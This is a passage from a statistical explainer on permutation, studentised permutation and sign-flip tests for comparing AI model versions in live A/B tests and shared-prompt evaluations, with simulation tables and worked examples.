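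For yes-or-no outcomes, Ding shows that the permutation test and Neyman's test become two familiar tests for comparing proportions. The permutation test calculates the standard error from one pooled success rate, while Neyman's test uses a separate rate for each arm. If the average null is true, the two arms have equal rates and the tests agree in large samples. So with yes-or-no outcomes and large samples, the ordinary permutation test does not reject too often, even if the arms differ in size and the users are fixed.

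### Rejecting the average null but not the sharp null

Neyman and Fisher argued about their two hypotheses at a meeting of the Royal Statistical Society in 1935. Some later statisticians thought the choice between them rarely affected the analysis. Ding quotes Paul Rosenbaum, who said in 2002 that in most cases the disagreement was "entirely without technical consequence".

In Ding's simulations, the two tests' results differed only slightly in the balanced experiment described earlier, but much more in an unbalanced one with 70 units in the new arm and 30 in the old. Ding drew the potential outcomes from normal distributions with means of 0.1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.25, then kept them fixed while reassigning the versions 1,000 times.

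| Result at the 5% level | Equal arms (50 and 50) | Unequal arms (70 and 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither test rejects | 488 | 930 |
| Only Neyman's test rejects | 15 | 62 |
| Only the permutation test rejects | 0 | 0 |
| Both tests reject | 497 | 8 |

In the unequal experiment, the permutation test rejected in only 0.8% of assignments, although the sharp null was false. Neyman's test rejected in 7%. The permutation test was less likely to detect that the versions differed than a test that ignores the data and rejects at random 5% of the time.

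Ding explains these results with a large-sample formula for the difference between the two variances:

reshuffled − Neyman's ≈ (1/N_old − 1/N_new)(S_new² − S_old²) + τ²/N.

The product on the right comes from dividing the variances by the wrong arm sizes, and it is zero when the arms are the same size. The term τ²/N comes from the pooling described in the first section. The means and variances of the distributions from which Ding drew the outcomes give a reshuffled variance about 4% larger than Neyman's with equal arms and about 65% larger with unequal ones.

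The conservatism of Neyman's test does not cause the paradox. If an analyst could use the true variance, which is smaller, the test would reject the average null even more often, and the paradox would be more common.

In practice, an analyst who rejects the average null can reject the sharp null too, whatever the permutation test shows.

The disagreement also appears outside simulations designed to produce it. In a hypothetical data set that Ding takes from Rosenbaum, 18 of 32 treated units and 5 of 21 control units have a positive outcome. The permutation test gives a p-value of 0.026, while Neyman's approach, with an improved variance estimate, gives 0.004, so only Neyman's approach rejects its null hypothesis at the 1% level.

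Harvard students timed the flights of paper helicopters, varying four features, including paper type and wing length, and flying each of the 16 combinations twice. Neyman's method found 7 of 15 effects significant at the 5% level, while the permutation test found 2. With only 32 flights, Neyman's large-sample approximation may be unreliable, so some of the additional findings could be false. Ding still recommends permutation tests for small samples and exact inference.

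### Experiments with three versions

Companies sometimes test several candidate models at once. Ding and Dasgupta studied permutation tests for such experiments based on the F statistic, which compares variation between the arms' means with variation within the arms. With only two arms, a two-sided permutation test based on F is equivalent to one based on the difference in means.

The simulation used three model versions with equal average outcomes, so every rejection of the null hypothesis of equal averages was a false positive. Each experiment kept its users' potential outcomes fixed over 2,000 random assignments. For each assignment, the test used 2,000 random relabellings at a nominal level of 5%. The table lists arm sizes and standard deviations in the same order.

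| Arm sizes | Standard deviations | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15, 15, 15 | 1, 1.2, 1.5 | 1.0% |
| 40, 40, 40 | 1, 1.2, 1.5 | 1.8% |
| 15, 15, 15 | 1, 2, 3 | 2.3% |
| 40, 40, 40 | 1, 2, 3 | 1.6% |
| 10, 20, 30 | 1, 2, 3 | 1.6% |
| 20, 30, 50 | 1, 2, 3 | 1.4% |
| 10, 20, 30 | 1, 3, 5 | 1.5% |
| 20, 30, 50 | 1, 3, 5 | 1.1% |
| 30, 20, 10 | 1, 2, 3 | 13.3% |
| 50, 30, 20 | 1, 2, 3 | 12.6% |
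| 30, 20, 10 | 1, 3, 5 | 18.9% |
| 50, 30, 20 | 1, 3, 5 | 14.6% |

When the arms are equal in size, the low rejection rates come from the effect-variance term in Neyman's formula. Ding and Dasgupta generated each user's outcomes under the three versions independently, so the individual effects varied widely. When the arms differed in size, the test was conservative if the largest arm had the most variable outcomes and rejected far too often if the smallest arm did.

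The false-positive rate fell from 18.9% to 14.6% as the experiment grew from 60 to 100 users. But the smallest arm's share also rose from 17% to 20%, so the drop is not clear evidence that more users would fix the problem. A company that keeps most users on its current model and gives small arms to two experimental ones faces the same risk of false positives if the experimental models produce more variable outcomes.

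## The studentised permutation test for live A/B tests

The studentised permutation test divides the difference in means by its standard error before comparing it with the reshuffled values. In large samples it has the right false-positive rate for the average null, even when the arms differ in both size and variance. It is also exact when changing the version affects nobody.

### The procedure

Let Ȳ_new and Ȳ_old be the mean outcomes in the two arms, s_new² and s_old² the sample variances, and N_new and N_old the numbers of users. The test statistic is

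t = (Ȳ_new − Ȳ_old) / √(s_new²/N_new + s_old²/N_old).

The denominator is the unequal-variance standard error, which estimates each arm's variance separately. The test then takes four steps:

1. Compute t from the real data.
2. Reshuffle the version labels, keeping the sizes of the arms.
3. Recompute the difference and the standard error from the reshuffled arms, and divide one by the other to get t*.
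4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times, count the number b of reshuffles in which |t*| is at least |t|, and report p = (b + 1)/(B + 1).

Suppose two users of a new coding assistant finish a task in 8 and 30 minutes, while four users of the old one take 4, 5, 6 and 7 minutes. There are 15 ways to choose which two times carry the "new" label. Four of them are enough to show the difference between the tests:

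| Times labelled "new" | Difference in means | Standard error | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 30 (the real labels) | 13.5 | 11.02 | 1.23 |
| 7 and 30 | 12.75 | 11.53 | 1.11 |
| 4 and 5 | −8.25 | 5.79 | −1.43 |
| 4 and 6 | −7.5 | 5.95 | −1.26 |

No other labelling gives a difference as large as 13.5 in either direction, so the ordinary test has a two-sided p-value of 1/15, or 0.07. But the large difference comes from one slow user, who also makes the standard error large. Two other labellings give a larger |t|, so the studentised p-value is 3/15, or 0.20.

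Step 3 has to recompute both the difference and the standard error. Dividing every difference by the original standard error gives the same result as the ordinary permutation test, because dividing by a constant does not change the order of the differences.

### Why it works

In the 10% rollout where the new version is more variable, reshuffling makes the difference in means vary too little. The studentised test leaves that variance unchanged but divides each difference, observed or reshuffled, by a standard error calculated from the same two groups.

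| | Real experiment | After reshuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the difference | 0.064 | 0.038 |
| Typical standard error in the denominator | 0.064 | 0.038 |
| Standard deviation of the ratio | 1 | 1 |

The standard error shrinks along with the difference because the analyst recomputes it from the reshuffled arms, both of which contain a mix of old and new outcomes. If the observed difference is 0.10, the ordinary test compares it with 0.038 and gives a p-value of about 0.009. The studentised test gives about 0.12.

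Chung and Romano prove the general result in their Theorem 2.2. For any number x, they compare the share of reshuffled values t* that are at most x with the probability that a standard normal variable is at most x. As the sample grows, the largest gap between the two, over all x, shrinks to zero. When the average null is true, the real statistic also approaches a standard normal distribution, so the reshuffled values provide the right cut-off. Statisticians call a statistic asymptotically pivotal if its large-sample distribution does not depend on unknown quantities such as the two variances.

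The theorem has four conditions:

- The outcomes are independent random samples from the two populations.
- Their variances are finite and not zero.
- Both arms grow, and the new arm's share of users settles at a value strictly between 0 and 1.
- The variance estimate is accurate in large samples from either population and from the mixture of the two.

The sample variance meets the last condition whenever the variances are finite. The data need not follow a bell curve.

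The theorem holds even when the means differ. So if the new version is better, the two-sided 5% cut-off still approaches 1.96 while t grows with the sample size, and the chance of detecting the improvement approaches 100%.

The idea predates the theorem, and Chung and Romano credit it to Neuhaus, who in 1993 studied censored data, where some subjects leave a study before the event of interest. Janssen proved the result for means in 1997, and others extended it to variances, correlations and rank tests.

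Ritzwoller and colleagues tested the method on the log earnings of 29,140 men and 21,602 women from a 2009 US survey. They shifted both sets to have a mean of zero, so that the average null was true. The variance was 0.531 for men and 0.392 for women. They then drew 2,000 samples of 100 people for each of several proportions of men. The ordinary test rejected too often, and more so when they cut the women's variance to a third, while the studentised test's rejection rate stayed close to the nominal rate. For samples that are 10% men, the large-sample formula gives the ordinary test a false-positive rate of about 8% with the original variances and 25% with the women's variance reduced.

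A simulation in *Fast Approximation of Small p-values in Permutation Tests by Partitioning the Permutations* (2016) shows the same pattern. With 20, 40 or 60 observations in one group and 100 in the other, the ordinary test was inaccurate, while the studentised test was accurate. When the groups were the same size, the ordinary test was also largely accurate.

### Why a pooled variance does not work

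The classic t-test uses one pooled variance for both arms. Dividing by a standard error of this kind leaves the permutation test exactly as it was. The reason is that the total variation in the outcomes does not change when the labels move:

total sum of squares = sum of squares within the arms + (N_new N_old / N) × (difference in means)².

A relabelling with a larger difference between the arms has less variation within them. Its pooled variance, which is the sum of squares within the arms divided by N − 2, is therefore smaller, and so is the denominator of its t statistic. The difference and the pooled t statistic rank the relabellings in the same order, so they give the same p-value.

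In the 10% rollout, the pooled standard error is about 0.038 both before and after reshuffling. The real pooled statistic therefore has a standard deviation of 0.064/0.038, or about 1.7, compared with 1 for the reshuffled statistic.

The same equation shows that when the arms are equal in size, the unequal-variance standard error depends only on the sum of squares within the arms, so the studentised and ordinary tests of the mean give identical p-values. An analyst with a 50/50 split therefore gains nothing from studentising, and doesn't need to do it in large samples.

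### When the users are fixed

If the conclusion is only about the users in the experiment, the studentised test becomes somewhat conservative. Wu and Ding prove that the reshuffled statistic still approaches a standard normal distribution, but that the real one approaches a normal distribution with a variance a of at most 1. Neyman's variance formula gives its value for two versions:

a = 1 − (S_τ²/N) / (S_new²/N_new + S_old²/N_old).

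S_τ² is again the variance of the individual effects. In the 10% rollout, if individual effects are unrelated to the old scores, a is about 0.93 and the test rejects a true average null about 4.2% of the time.

The test has two guarantees, which *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) attributes to Ding and Dasgupta. It is exact in any sample under the sharp null, and in large samples it rejects a true average null no more often than the stated significance level. The second guarantee requires that a few users with extreme outcomes not dominate the result, so Wu and Ding assume that the average fourth power of the outcomes' deviations from their mean stays bounded as the experiment grows.

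For an experiment with several versions, the studentised statistic is

X² = Σ (N_j/s_j²) (Ȳ_j − Ȳ_w)².

The sum runs over the versions j, and Ȳ_w is the average of the arms' means, weighted by N_j/s_j², so an arm with noisy outcomes or few users counts for less. For two versions, X² equals t².

Wu and Ding's simulations cover three and four arms. The three-arm experiment had outcomes with standard deviations of 1, 2 and 3. The four-arm experiment combined two features that could each be on or off, with standard deviations of 3, 1, 1 and 3. All arms were equal in size, with 5, 20 or 40 units each. Each simulation kept the potential outcomes fixed and made 10,000 random assignments, with 2,500 reshuffles per assignment.

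The F statistic, which uses a pooled variance, gave too many small p-values at every sample size. Equal arm sizes protect against this when comparing two versions, but not three or four. In the four-arm experiment, Wu and Ding's large-sample distribution implies that F has a false-positive rate of about 7% at the 5% level and 2.5% at the 1% level. With five units per arm, the p-values from X² were far from their large-sample behaviour. With 20 they were close to it, and increasing to 40 made little difference.

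In Ding and Dasgupta's simulations, F was conservative with three equal arms because individual effects varied so widely. Wu and Ding made each unit's outcomes proportional to one another, which leaves less of this variation to offset the error in F.

The choice of statistic can also change a conclusion from real data. In an experiment by Charness and Gneezy, three groups of 40 students received no payment, a small payment or a large payment to go to the gym. The variances of the change in weekly visits were 0.15, 0.39 and 1.49, respectively. Wu and Ding tested whether the two payments together had any average effect. The permutation test gave a p-value of 0.0027 with X² and 0.0159 with F, so only the test with X² rejected the hypothesis of no effect at the 1% level. For the hypothesis that all three groups had equal means, F gave the smaller p-value, 0.0001 compared with 0.0049 for X².

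### Medians and ranks

Companies often compare medians when a few extreme values would distort the mean, as with response times. The ordinary permutation test is less reliable for medians than for means. The precision of a sample median depends on how tightly outcomes cluster around the true median, which the probability density f at that point measures. Chung and Romano give the variances for two versions with the same median. With arms of equal size, and after multiplying by N, they become

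true variance = ½ (1/f_new² + 1/f_old²),  reshuffled variance = 4 / (f_new + f_old)².

The first is larger unless the two densities are equal. So even with arms of equal size, the test rejects too often in large samples whenever the densities differ.

Chung and Romano checked this with one-sided tests at the 5% level, running 10,000 simulations for each case. The first pair in the table is two normal distributions, one much more spread out than the other. The second pair is a Laplace and an exponential distribution, which have different shapes but the same median and the same density at the median.

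| Users in the two arms | Normal pair: ordinary | Normal pair: studentised | Laplace and exponential: ordinary | Laplace and exponential: studentised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 10.8% | 8.0% | 4.2% | 3.9% |
| 13 and 21 | 15.2% | 14.6% | 4.6% | 4.2% |
| 51 and 101 | 13.2% | 9.5% | 4.8% | 4.4% |
| 101 and 101 | 23.1% | 6.2% | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| 201 and 201 | 22.7% | 5.2% | 4.6% | 5.1% |
| 401 and 401 | 22.5% | 5.3% | 5.0% | 5.3% |

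Larger samples do not improve the ordinary test on the normal pair. With standard deviations of 1 and 5, the variance formulas give a large-sample rate of about 22%, which matches the last rows. The ordinary test works on the Laplace and exponential pair because their densities agree.

Studentising corrects the test for medians, but the correction improves slowly as the samples grow. With 13 and 21 users, it reduces the error only from 15.2% to 14.6%. The standard error of a median is hard to estimate from few observations, and Chung and Romano used a bootstrap formula for it. (A bootstrap draws new samples from the observed data, with replacement, to see how much an estimate varies.) The permutation test is still exact when the two distributions are identical, even if the standard error is poorly estimated.

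Rank tests have a similar problem. The Wilcoxon test, also known as the Mann–Whitney test, compares each user of the new version with each user of the old one and counts how often the new version's user has the higher outcome. The relevant null hypothesis is that this happens half the time, which is different from the average being unchanged. If every user scores 5 under the old version, and the new one gives 60% of them a 6 and the rest a 2, the new version has the higher outcome in 60% of the pairs but lowers the average to 4.4.

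Suppose each arm has n users. Scores under the old version all lie close to the median, while scores under the new version are equally likely to be far above or far below it. The share of pairs that the new version wins equals the share of its users who score far above the median, which has a variance of 1/(4n). Reshuffling gives a variance of about 1/(6n). A nominal 5% two-sided test therefore rejects about 11% of the time, even though each version wins half the pairs on average and the arms are the same size.

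Ritzwoller and colleagues describe a studentised Wilcoxon test, which estimates the variance from the ranks. The test is exact when the two distributions are equal, and it has the right error rate in large samples when each model version wins half the pairs. If there are no ties, its reshuffled distribution depends only on the sizes of the arms, so analysts can tabulate it once and reuse it. The ordinary two-sample Wilcoxon test is widely used, appearing in about a third of the papers in the journal *Experimental Economics* in 2009.

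### Confidence intervals

The analyst builds a confidence interval as before, by subtracting different constants c from the outcomes in the new arm, but now runs the studentised test for each c. In large samples the interval is close to the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, so it has the correct width in the 10% rollout.

The interval always contains the estimate, because subtracting the estimate makes t zero and the p-value 1. Wu and Ding suggest starting the search for the interval's limits from the normal approximation. In their four-arm example with ten units per arm, the permutation intervals for single effects were almost indistinguishable from that approximation, but the joint region for two effects was noticeably larger.

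A search over values of c can also go wrong because the set of values the test does not reject may have gaps or extend to infinity, as Young (2023) warns in *Asymptotically Robust Permutation-based Randomization Confidence Intervals for Parametric OLS Regression*. Young derives a way to calculate the limits directly and provides a Stata program for it.

### Adjusting for what is known about each user

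An A/B test can detect smaller effects if the analyst adjusts for data from before the experiment, such as each user's average rating last month. If last month's rating has a correlation of 0.7 with the current one under both versions, adjusting for it removes 49% of the variance, which is about as useful as doubling the number of users.

The usual method is a regression. Let V be 1 for users of the new version and 0 for the others, and let x be a user's earlier rating minus the average earlier rating. The analyst fits

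Y = α + τV + βx + γVx

and divides the estimate of τ by a heteroskedasticity-robust standard error, one that allows the variance to differ between users. The last term, an interaction, lets the effect of the new version depend on the earlier rating. For the permutation test, the analyst reshuffles V, multiplies the reshuffled V by x to rebuild the interaction, and fits the whole regression again.

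Young reports that DiCiccio and Romano proved in 2017 that studentised permutation tests in regressions agree in large samples with conventional robust tests, even when effects vary. Their proof assumes that all observations come from one distribution. Zhao and Ding added results for regressions with interactions, which they use to make the test of the average effect more powerful.

Young extends the theory to observations that are independent but come from different distributions. Live experiments often produce such data, because people who arrive at different times of day differ. In a restaurant experiment in China that Young cites, bills were highest in the middle of the night.

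If the analyst shuffles the finished column Vx instead of rebuilding it, the test is generally no longer exact under the sharp null. Shuffling outcomes or regression residuals also gives an inexact test, which may be wrong even in large samples when variances differ. The regression must include x on its own as well as in the interaction, because otherwise the reshuffled statistics can become too large, and the test then rarely detects a real effect.

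Wu and Ding describe a simpler adjustment for categories such as language or country. The analyst reshuffles labels only within each category, then combines the categories' differences and variances according to category size. Their theory covers a fixed number of large categories.

Interactions are common in practice. Young looked at 53 published papers based on randomized experiments, and 34 of them interacted the treatment with other variables. For 39 of the 53 papers, Young compared permutation and conventional results on more than 3,000 treatment measures, and the patterns closely matched those in simulations.

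Testing one change is also harder when a company changes several things at once, such as a model and its system prompt. In the published experiments, of more than 2,500 treatment measures in regressions with several treatments, experimenters had randomized only 94 independently of the others. Without independent randomization, a permutation test of one change depends, in small samples, on what the analyst assumes about the effects of the others. Young tries every possible effect of the other changes and reports the largest p-value, which in practice seems to keep 80% to 90% of the power of conventional tests.

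### The case for Welch's test or a bootstrap

Welch's t-test uses the same statistic t but takes its cut-off from a t distribution instead of from reshuffled data. In large samples it is valid under the same broad conditions as the permutation test, and a bootstrap usually is too, so reshuffling may seem unnecessary.

In many A/B tests, the large-sample approximation is good enough. Wu and Ding used both methods to test four hypotheses about the gym experiment. Reshuffling X² gave p-values of 0.0027, 0.0049, 0.0049 and 0.479, and the large-sample approximation gave 0.0025, 0.0042, 0.0034 and 0.472. The choice hardly matters when each arm has thousands of users and outcomes are not too rare or extreme.

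Chung and Romano reply that the permutation test, unlike either alternative, is also exact when the two distributions are identical. The permutation test loses almost no power in large samples. *Permutation Tests at Nonparametric Rates* (2021) reaches the same conclusion for a wider class of statistics, finding that the robust permutation test detects small differences as well as a test with a conventional cut-off.

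Exactness can matter a lot when outcomes are rare. Suppose 100 users each attempt a task, and five of them will fail whichever version they get, so the sharp null is true. The company gives the new version to 20 users at random. There is a 32% chance that none of the five gets it. The failure rates are then 0% for the new version and 6.25% for the old, and t is −2.29. Welch's test gives a p-value of about 0.024, so the company would wrongly conclude that the new version is better. The test's false-positive rate is therefore about 32%.

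A bootstrap has the same problem. If none of the 20 users had a failure, no resample of them will contain one, so the estimated uncertainty comes only from the old arm.

The studentised permutation test gives the same t statistic, −2.29, but 32% of the relabellings also put no failures in the new arm, so the p-value is 0.32. At the 5% level, this test rejects only if all five failures land in the new arm, which happens about 0.02% of the time. The test would need more failures to have much chance of detecting a real difference.

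The studentised permutation test is exact only when the new version changes nobody's outcome, or when outcomes have the same distribution under both versions. If effects vary but average zero, the test relies on large samples, as Welch's test does.

### Small samples and very small new arms

Studentising does not help in the six-unit example from the first section. The arms are equal in size, so the p-values stay the same and the false-positive rate is still 10%.

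A small new arm has little effect on the test's accuracy if outcomes are normally distributed under both versions. With five new users and thousands of old ones, the real and reshuffled statistics both roughly follow a t distribution with four degrees of freedom. The cut-off automatically rises from 1.96 to about 2.78 to account for uncertainty in the variance estimate.

The risk comes from rare, large effects. Suppose a new version raises 95% of users' scores by 1 point and lowers the other 5% by 19, so the average effect is zero. Scores under the old version follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and 10,000 users stay on it. If only ten users get the new version, there is a 60% chance that none of them has the large loss. The new arm then looks a point better, and its variance doesn't reflect the losses. In those cases the studentised test gives a significant result in favour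 of the new version about 80% of the time, so its overall false-positive rate is about 48%. With 100 users in the new arm, the rate falls to about 9%.

The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it describes what happens as both arms grow. The number of users in the new arm matters more than their share of the total. If 1% of a million users get the new model, that is 10,000 people, enough to reveal a loss that affects one user in 20. An early rollout to a few dozen users is too small for this, whether the analysis uses reshuffling or Welch's test.

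When the arms are very small, a reshuffle can also leave both arms with no variation in their outcomes. The standard error is then zero, and t is undefined or infinite. Many students in the gym experiment had a change of exactly zero, so Wu and Ding added a tiny amount of random noise to every outcome to prevent this.

For pass-or-fail outcomes, some methods give valid tests of the average null at any sample size. One method, which Sudijono and colleagues trace to Chiba and to Rigdon and Hudgens, runs a permutation test for every list of individual effects that fits the data and averages zero, then reports the largest p-value. This can take a lot of computing.

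Doubling the p-value of a single one-sided permutation test, as described in the first section, is much quicker. The two-sided version multiplies the smaller of the two one-sided p-values by four, so to reject at the 5% level, the smaller p-value must be at most 1.25% instead of the usual 2.5%. The stricter threshold makes sense for a small trial of a new version, but in a large trial the ordinary test of pass-or-fail outcomes already has an acceptable error rate.

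## Comparing two versions on the same prompts

Offline evaluations usually give both versions the same prompts. The analyst can then take the difference between the two scores on each prompt, which removes the variation between easy and hard prompts. If the two versions' scores are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.8 across prompts, the difference has a fifth of the variance it would have with separate prompts for each version.

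### The sign-flip test

Let dᵢ be the new version's score on prompt i minus the old version's. Swapping the two labels on that prompt turns dᵢ into −dᵢ, so a permutation test for n shared prompts works like this:

1. Compute the mean difference.
2. Multiply each difference by +1 or −1 and recompute the mean.
3. Repeat step 2 for all 2ⁿ sign patterns, or for B random ones if n is more than about 20.
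4. Report the share of patterns whose mean is at least as far from zero as the real one. With random patterns, the p-value is again (b + 1)/(B + 1).

Suppose the new version scores 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 points higher on five prompts and 1 point lower on a sixth. The differences add up to 8. Of the 64 possible sign patterns, 4 give a total of 8 or more, because at most one of the three 1-point differences can be negative and the rest must be positive. Another 4 give −8 or less, so the two-sided p-value is 8/64, or 0.125.

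Confidence intervals work as in a live test, except that the analyst subtracts the constant c from every difference.

The test is exact if the differences are symmetric around zero, meaning that a gain of any given size is as likely as a loss of the same size. The sharp null guarantees this because, if the change of version affects no prompt, the two answers to each prompt come from the same distribution and their labels are interchangeable. The average null guarantees only that gains and losses cancel on average.

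### Varying effects in large samples

When the prompts are an independent random sample, varying effects alone do not break the test in large samples. Write E(d) for the average difference in the population of prompts and E(d²) for the average squared difference. The variances of the mean are

true variance = [E(d²) − E(d)²] / n,  variance after flipping ≈ E(d²) / n.

Under the average null, E(d) is zero and the two variances agree, as *Don't Drop the Singletons* points out for paired experiments. Reshuffling in a live test with unequal arms divides each version's variance by the wrong number of users, but this cannot happen with shared prompts because every prompt gives one score for each version. As the number of prompts grows, the false-positive rate therefore approaches 5% and the coverage of a 95% interval approaches 95%.

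If the average has changed, flipping overestimates the variance by E(d)²/n, which usually reduces power only slightly. For a mean difference of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the flipped means spread out only 2% more than the real ones.

The agreement depends on each prompt being a separate draw from the population. It can fail in a live test that samples users individually, then pairs similar users and gives each version to one member of the pair. Suppose heavy users gain 1 point, light users lose 1 point, and the company pairs users with the same level of use. Both members of a pair then have the same effect. They are still two separate draws from the population, but the sign-flip test treats them as one. With n pairs, the flipped variance is too large by 0.5/n, so the test is conservative. For this case, *Don't Drop the Singletons* recommends a studentised test with a standard error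 designed for matched pairs.

The sign-flip test is also conservative when the conclusion covers only the prompts tested. Ritzwoller and colleagues note that in experiments on a finite population, this kind of conservatism typically remains unless the sample is a tiny fraction of the population.

### Pass-or-fail results and McNemar's test

Suppose each version answers each prompt once, and each answer passes or fails. The difference is then +1 if only the new version passes, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. Its mean is the probability of +1 minus the probability of −1. If the mean is zero, these probabilities are equal and the distribution is symmetric about zero. The average null therefore implies the symmetry that the sign-flip test requires, so the test is exact for any number of independently sampled prompts, however much the effects vary. *Limitations of Randomization Tests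 in Finite Samples* (Dutz and Zhang, 2025) mentions this case as an exception to its general result, which a later part of this section explains.

Prompts on which the versions agree contribute zero whatever their sign, so the test depends only on the discordant prompts, which exactly one version passes. Under the average null, each discordant prompt is equally likely to favour either version. The sign-flip test is then identical to McNemar's exact test, which compares the number of wins with a binomial distribution.

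For example, suppose two versions disagree on 12 of 100 prompts, and the new one wins 10 of them. The chance of 2 or fewer heads in 12 tosses of a fair coin is (1 + 12 + 66)/4,096, so the two-sided p-value is 158/4,096, or 0.039. A common approximation compares (10 − 2)²/12 with a chi-squared distribution and gives 0.021. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), a framework for large evaluations, uses the exact test only when there are fewer than 10 discordant prompts. But there is little reason to use the approximation, because a computer can calculate the exact p-value instantly even for thousands of discordant prompts. The two-sided exact test needs at least six discordant prompts to reject at the 5% level.

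*Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used sign flips on data of this kind. Four models classified 253 answers that Japanese companies gave to investors' questions by how firmly each one committed the company. The researchers compared every pair of models under 15 combinations of instructions and sampling temperature, for a total of 90 tests, each with 100,000 random sign patterns. At the 5% level, 41 tests rejected equal accuracy, but only 5 did after Holm's correction for multiple testing. Because the differences were all −1, 0 or 1, a binomial calculation would have given the same p-values without random patterns.

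Chang and colleagues also estimate the smallest difference that McNemar's test would detect with 80% power on these 253 items. Their estimate is 5 to 7 percentage points if models disagree on 20% to 30% of items, but the standard formula gives about 8 to 10 points. A difference of 5 to 7 points is close to the smallest observed difference that would be significant, so a true difference of that size would produce a significant result only about half the time.

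### Graded scores and repeated runs

The guarantee no longer holds when differences can take more values, because gains and losses of different sizes can then average to zero. Averaging two runs per version is enough to cause this. Each version's score is then 0, ½ or 1, and the difference can be −1, −½, 0, ½ or 1. Suppose the new version gains ½ on two-thirds of prompts and loses 1 on the rest, so the average effect is zero. In a sample of six prompts, all six are gains with probability (2/3)⁶, or 8.8%. The p-value is then 2/64, or 0.031, and the test rejects. It also rejects when all six are losses, which brings its false-positive rate to 8.9%.

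An analyst who has several runs can still get an exact test by choosing one run per version for each prompt, at random or in advance, and applying McNemar's test, but this reduces power. If a change raises the success rate from 50% to 60% on every prompt, the difference between single runs has a standard deviation of 0.7. Averaging ten runs per version reduces this to 0.22, which helps as much as using ten times as many prompts.

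### A rare failure that the sample misses

Suppose a safety change raises a graded score by 0.02 on 98% of prompts. On the other 2%, the new version refuses a harmless request and its score falls by 0.98. The average effect is 0.98 × 0.02 − 0.02 × 0.98, which is zero. The table shows what the sign-flip test does with 50 randomly chosen prompts.

| Large losses in the sample | Probability | Two-sided p-value |
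|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 0.000000000000002 |
| 1 | 37% | 1 |
| 2 | 19% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 6% | 0.25 |
| 4 or more | 2% | 0.125 or less |

If the sample contains no large loss, all 50 differences are +0.02. Only two of the 2⁵⁰ sign patterns give a mean that far from zero, so the test rejects with an extremely small p-value. The test's false-positive rate is about 36%, and nearly all these errors favour the new version. The 95% confidence interval in such a sample is the single point 0.02, because subtracting any other constant leaves 50 equal differences with the same sign, which the test rejects.

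Dividing by a standard error cannot help. The 50 differences are identical, so their standard deviation is zero and the t statistic is infinite. The sample includes none of the failures, so no calculation on these differences can detect them.

A larger sample lowers the false-positive rate, but not steadily. The rate is about 13% with 100 prompts, 20% with 150 and 9% with 200. It rises at 150 because a single large loss no longer outweighs the small gains on the other 149 prompts, so the test rejects the null hypothesis in samples with one loss as well as those with none.

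### Why no randomization test is exact for every zero average

Dutz and Zhang prove that no way of rearranging the data gives an exact test of the average null. In the usual theory, a randomization test needs a transformation that leaves the distribution of the data unchanged whenever the null hypothesis is true. The transformation must also change some distributions that the null rules out, or the test could never detect anything. Sign flips meet both requirements if the null hypothesis is symmetry around zero.

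When the differences can take only finitely many values, Dutz and Zhang turn the requirement into a simpler condition. There must be two possible data sets that are not reorderings of each other but have equal probability under every distribution the null allows. If the null is that the mean is zero and there are more than four possible values, no such pair exists. To prove this, they take any two data sets that are not reorderings of each other and construct a mean-zero distribution that gives them different probabilities. In most cases, this distribution puts nearly all the probability on two values, one on each side of zero, and a tiny amount on each of the others. The two large probabilities are adjusted to keep the mean at zero. The data set with more of the rare values is then much less probable.

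Averaging two runs per version already gives five possible differences, so the theorem covers that case. Dutz and Zhang also prove the result for continuous scores, including scores confined to a fixed range. You can infer almost nothing from the mean about the shape of a distribution over a few small intervals, because a little probability elsewhere can always bring the mean back to zero. With linear transformations such as sign flips, the only hypotheses you can test this way are symmetry around zero, narrower versions of it, and hypotheses about normal distributions.

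The result covers only tests that are exact because a distribution is unchanged, and other kinds of test can also control the false-positive rate. For example, Dutz and Zhang show that no randomization test on the original scores is exact for the hypothesis that the median is zero. But an analyst can count the positive differences and compare the count with coin tosses, which is exact for continuous scores. In the rare-failure example, this test would correctly show that most prompts improve, but it would not test the average difference.

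If scores lie between 0 and 1, there are also conservative tests of the average. Hoeffding's 1963 inequality limits how likely the mean of bounded observations is to fall far from its true value. With 50 prompts, a test based on it rejects at the 5% level only if the mean difference is at least 0.38. The test would not falsely reject because of 50 gains of 0.02, but it would also miss most real improvements.

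The theorem also doesn't quantify the error. If the differences have no rare extreme values, a few dozen prompts may bring the false-positive rate close to 5%. Dutz and Zhang conclude that analysts who use sign flips are not overlooking a better randomization test, and that research should focus on how such tests behave in large samples.

### The studentised paired test

The paired version of the t statistic is

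t = d̄ / (s / √n),

where d̄ is the mean difference and s is the standard deviation of the differences. The studentised test recomputes both after every flip. *Studentized sensitivity analysis for the sample average treatment effect* (2016) shows that in a paired experiment this test is exact under the sharp null and has the right error rate in large samples under the average null. *Permuting Incomplete Paired Data* (2016) cites two earlier papers that recommended it on the basis of theory and extensive simulations.

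For a difference in means, however, studentising has no effect on the p-value. Flipping signs does not change the squares of the differences, so their sum Q stays the same, and

s² = (Q − n d̄²) / (n − 1).

A sign pattern with a mean further from zero therefore has a smaller s, so the mean and the t statistic give identical p-values, as they do with the pooled variance in a live test. Running both is not a robustness check.

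Studentising does matter if the analyst ignores the pairing and reshuffles all 2n scores together. If the two versions' scores have a correlation of 0.8, the reshuffled mean differences have five times the variance of the real ones, so a test based on the raw mean difference is much too conservative. Konietschke and Pauly (2013), in *Bootstrapping and permuting paired t-test type statistics*, show that such schemes are still valid in large samples when they use a t-type statistic, because the standard error grows along with the spread of the reshuffled differences.

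Dividing by a standard error also matters for tests based on ranks. *A studentized permutation test for the nonparametric Behrens-Fisher problem in paired data* (Konietschke and Pauly, 2012) tests the null hypothesis that the new version's score on one random prompt has a ½ chance of beating the old version's score on another, with ties counting as half. The test ranks all 2n scores together and divides the difference between the two versions' mean ranks by a standard error that accounts for the pairing. It then swaps scores within prompts and recomputes the ratio. Without the division, the swapped and real statistics have different distributions if one version's scores vary more.

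Their simulations compared the method with Munzel's test, which takes its cut-off from a t distribution. With 20 or 30 pairs, the two tests had similar power. The simulations of false-positive rates and confidence intervals used only 7 or 10 pairs, with 10,000 runs for each setting:

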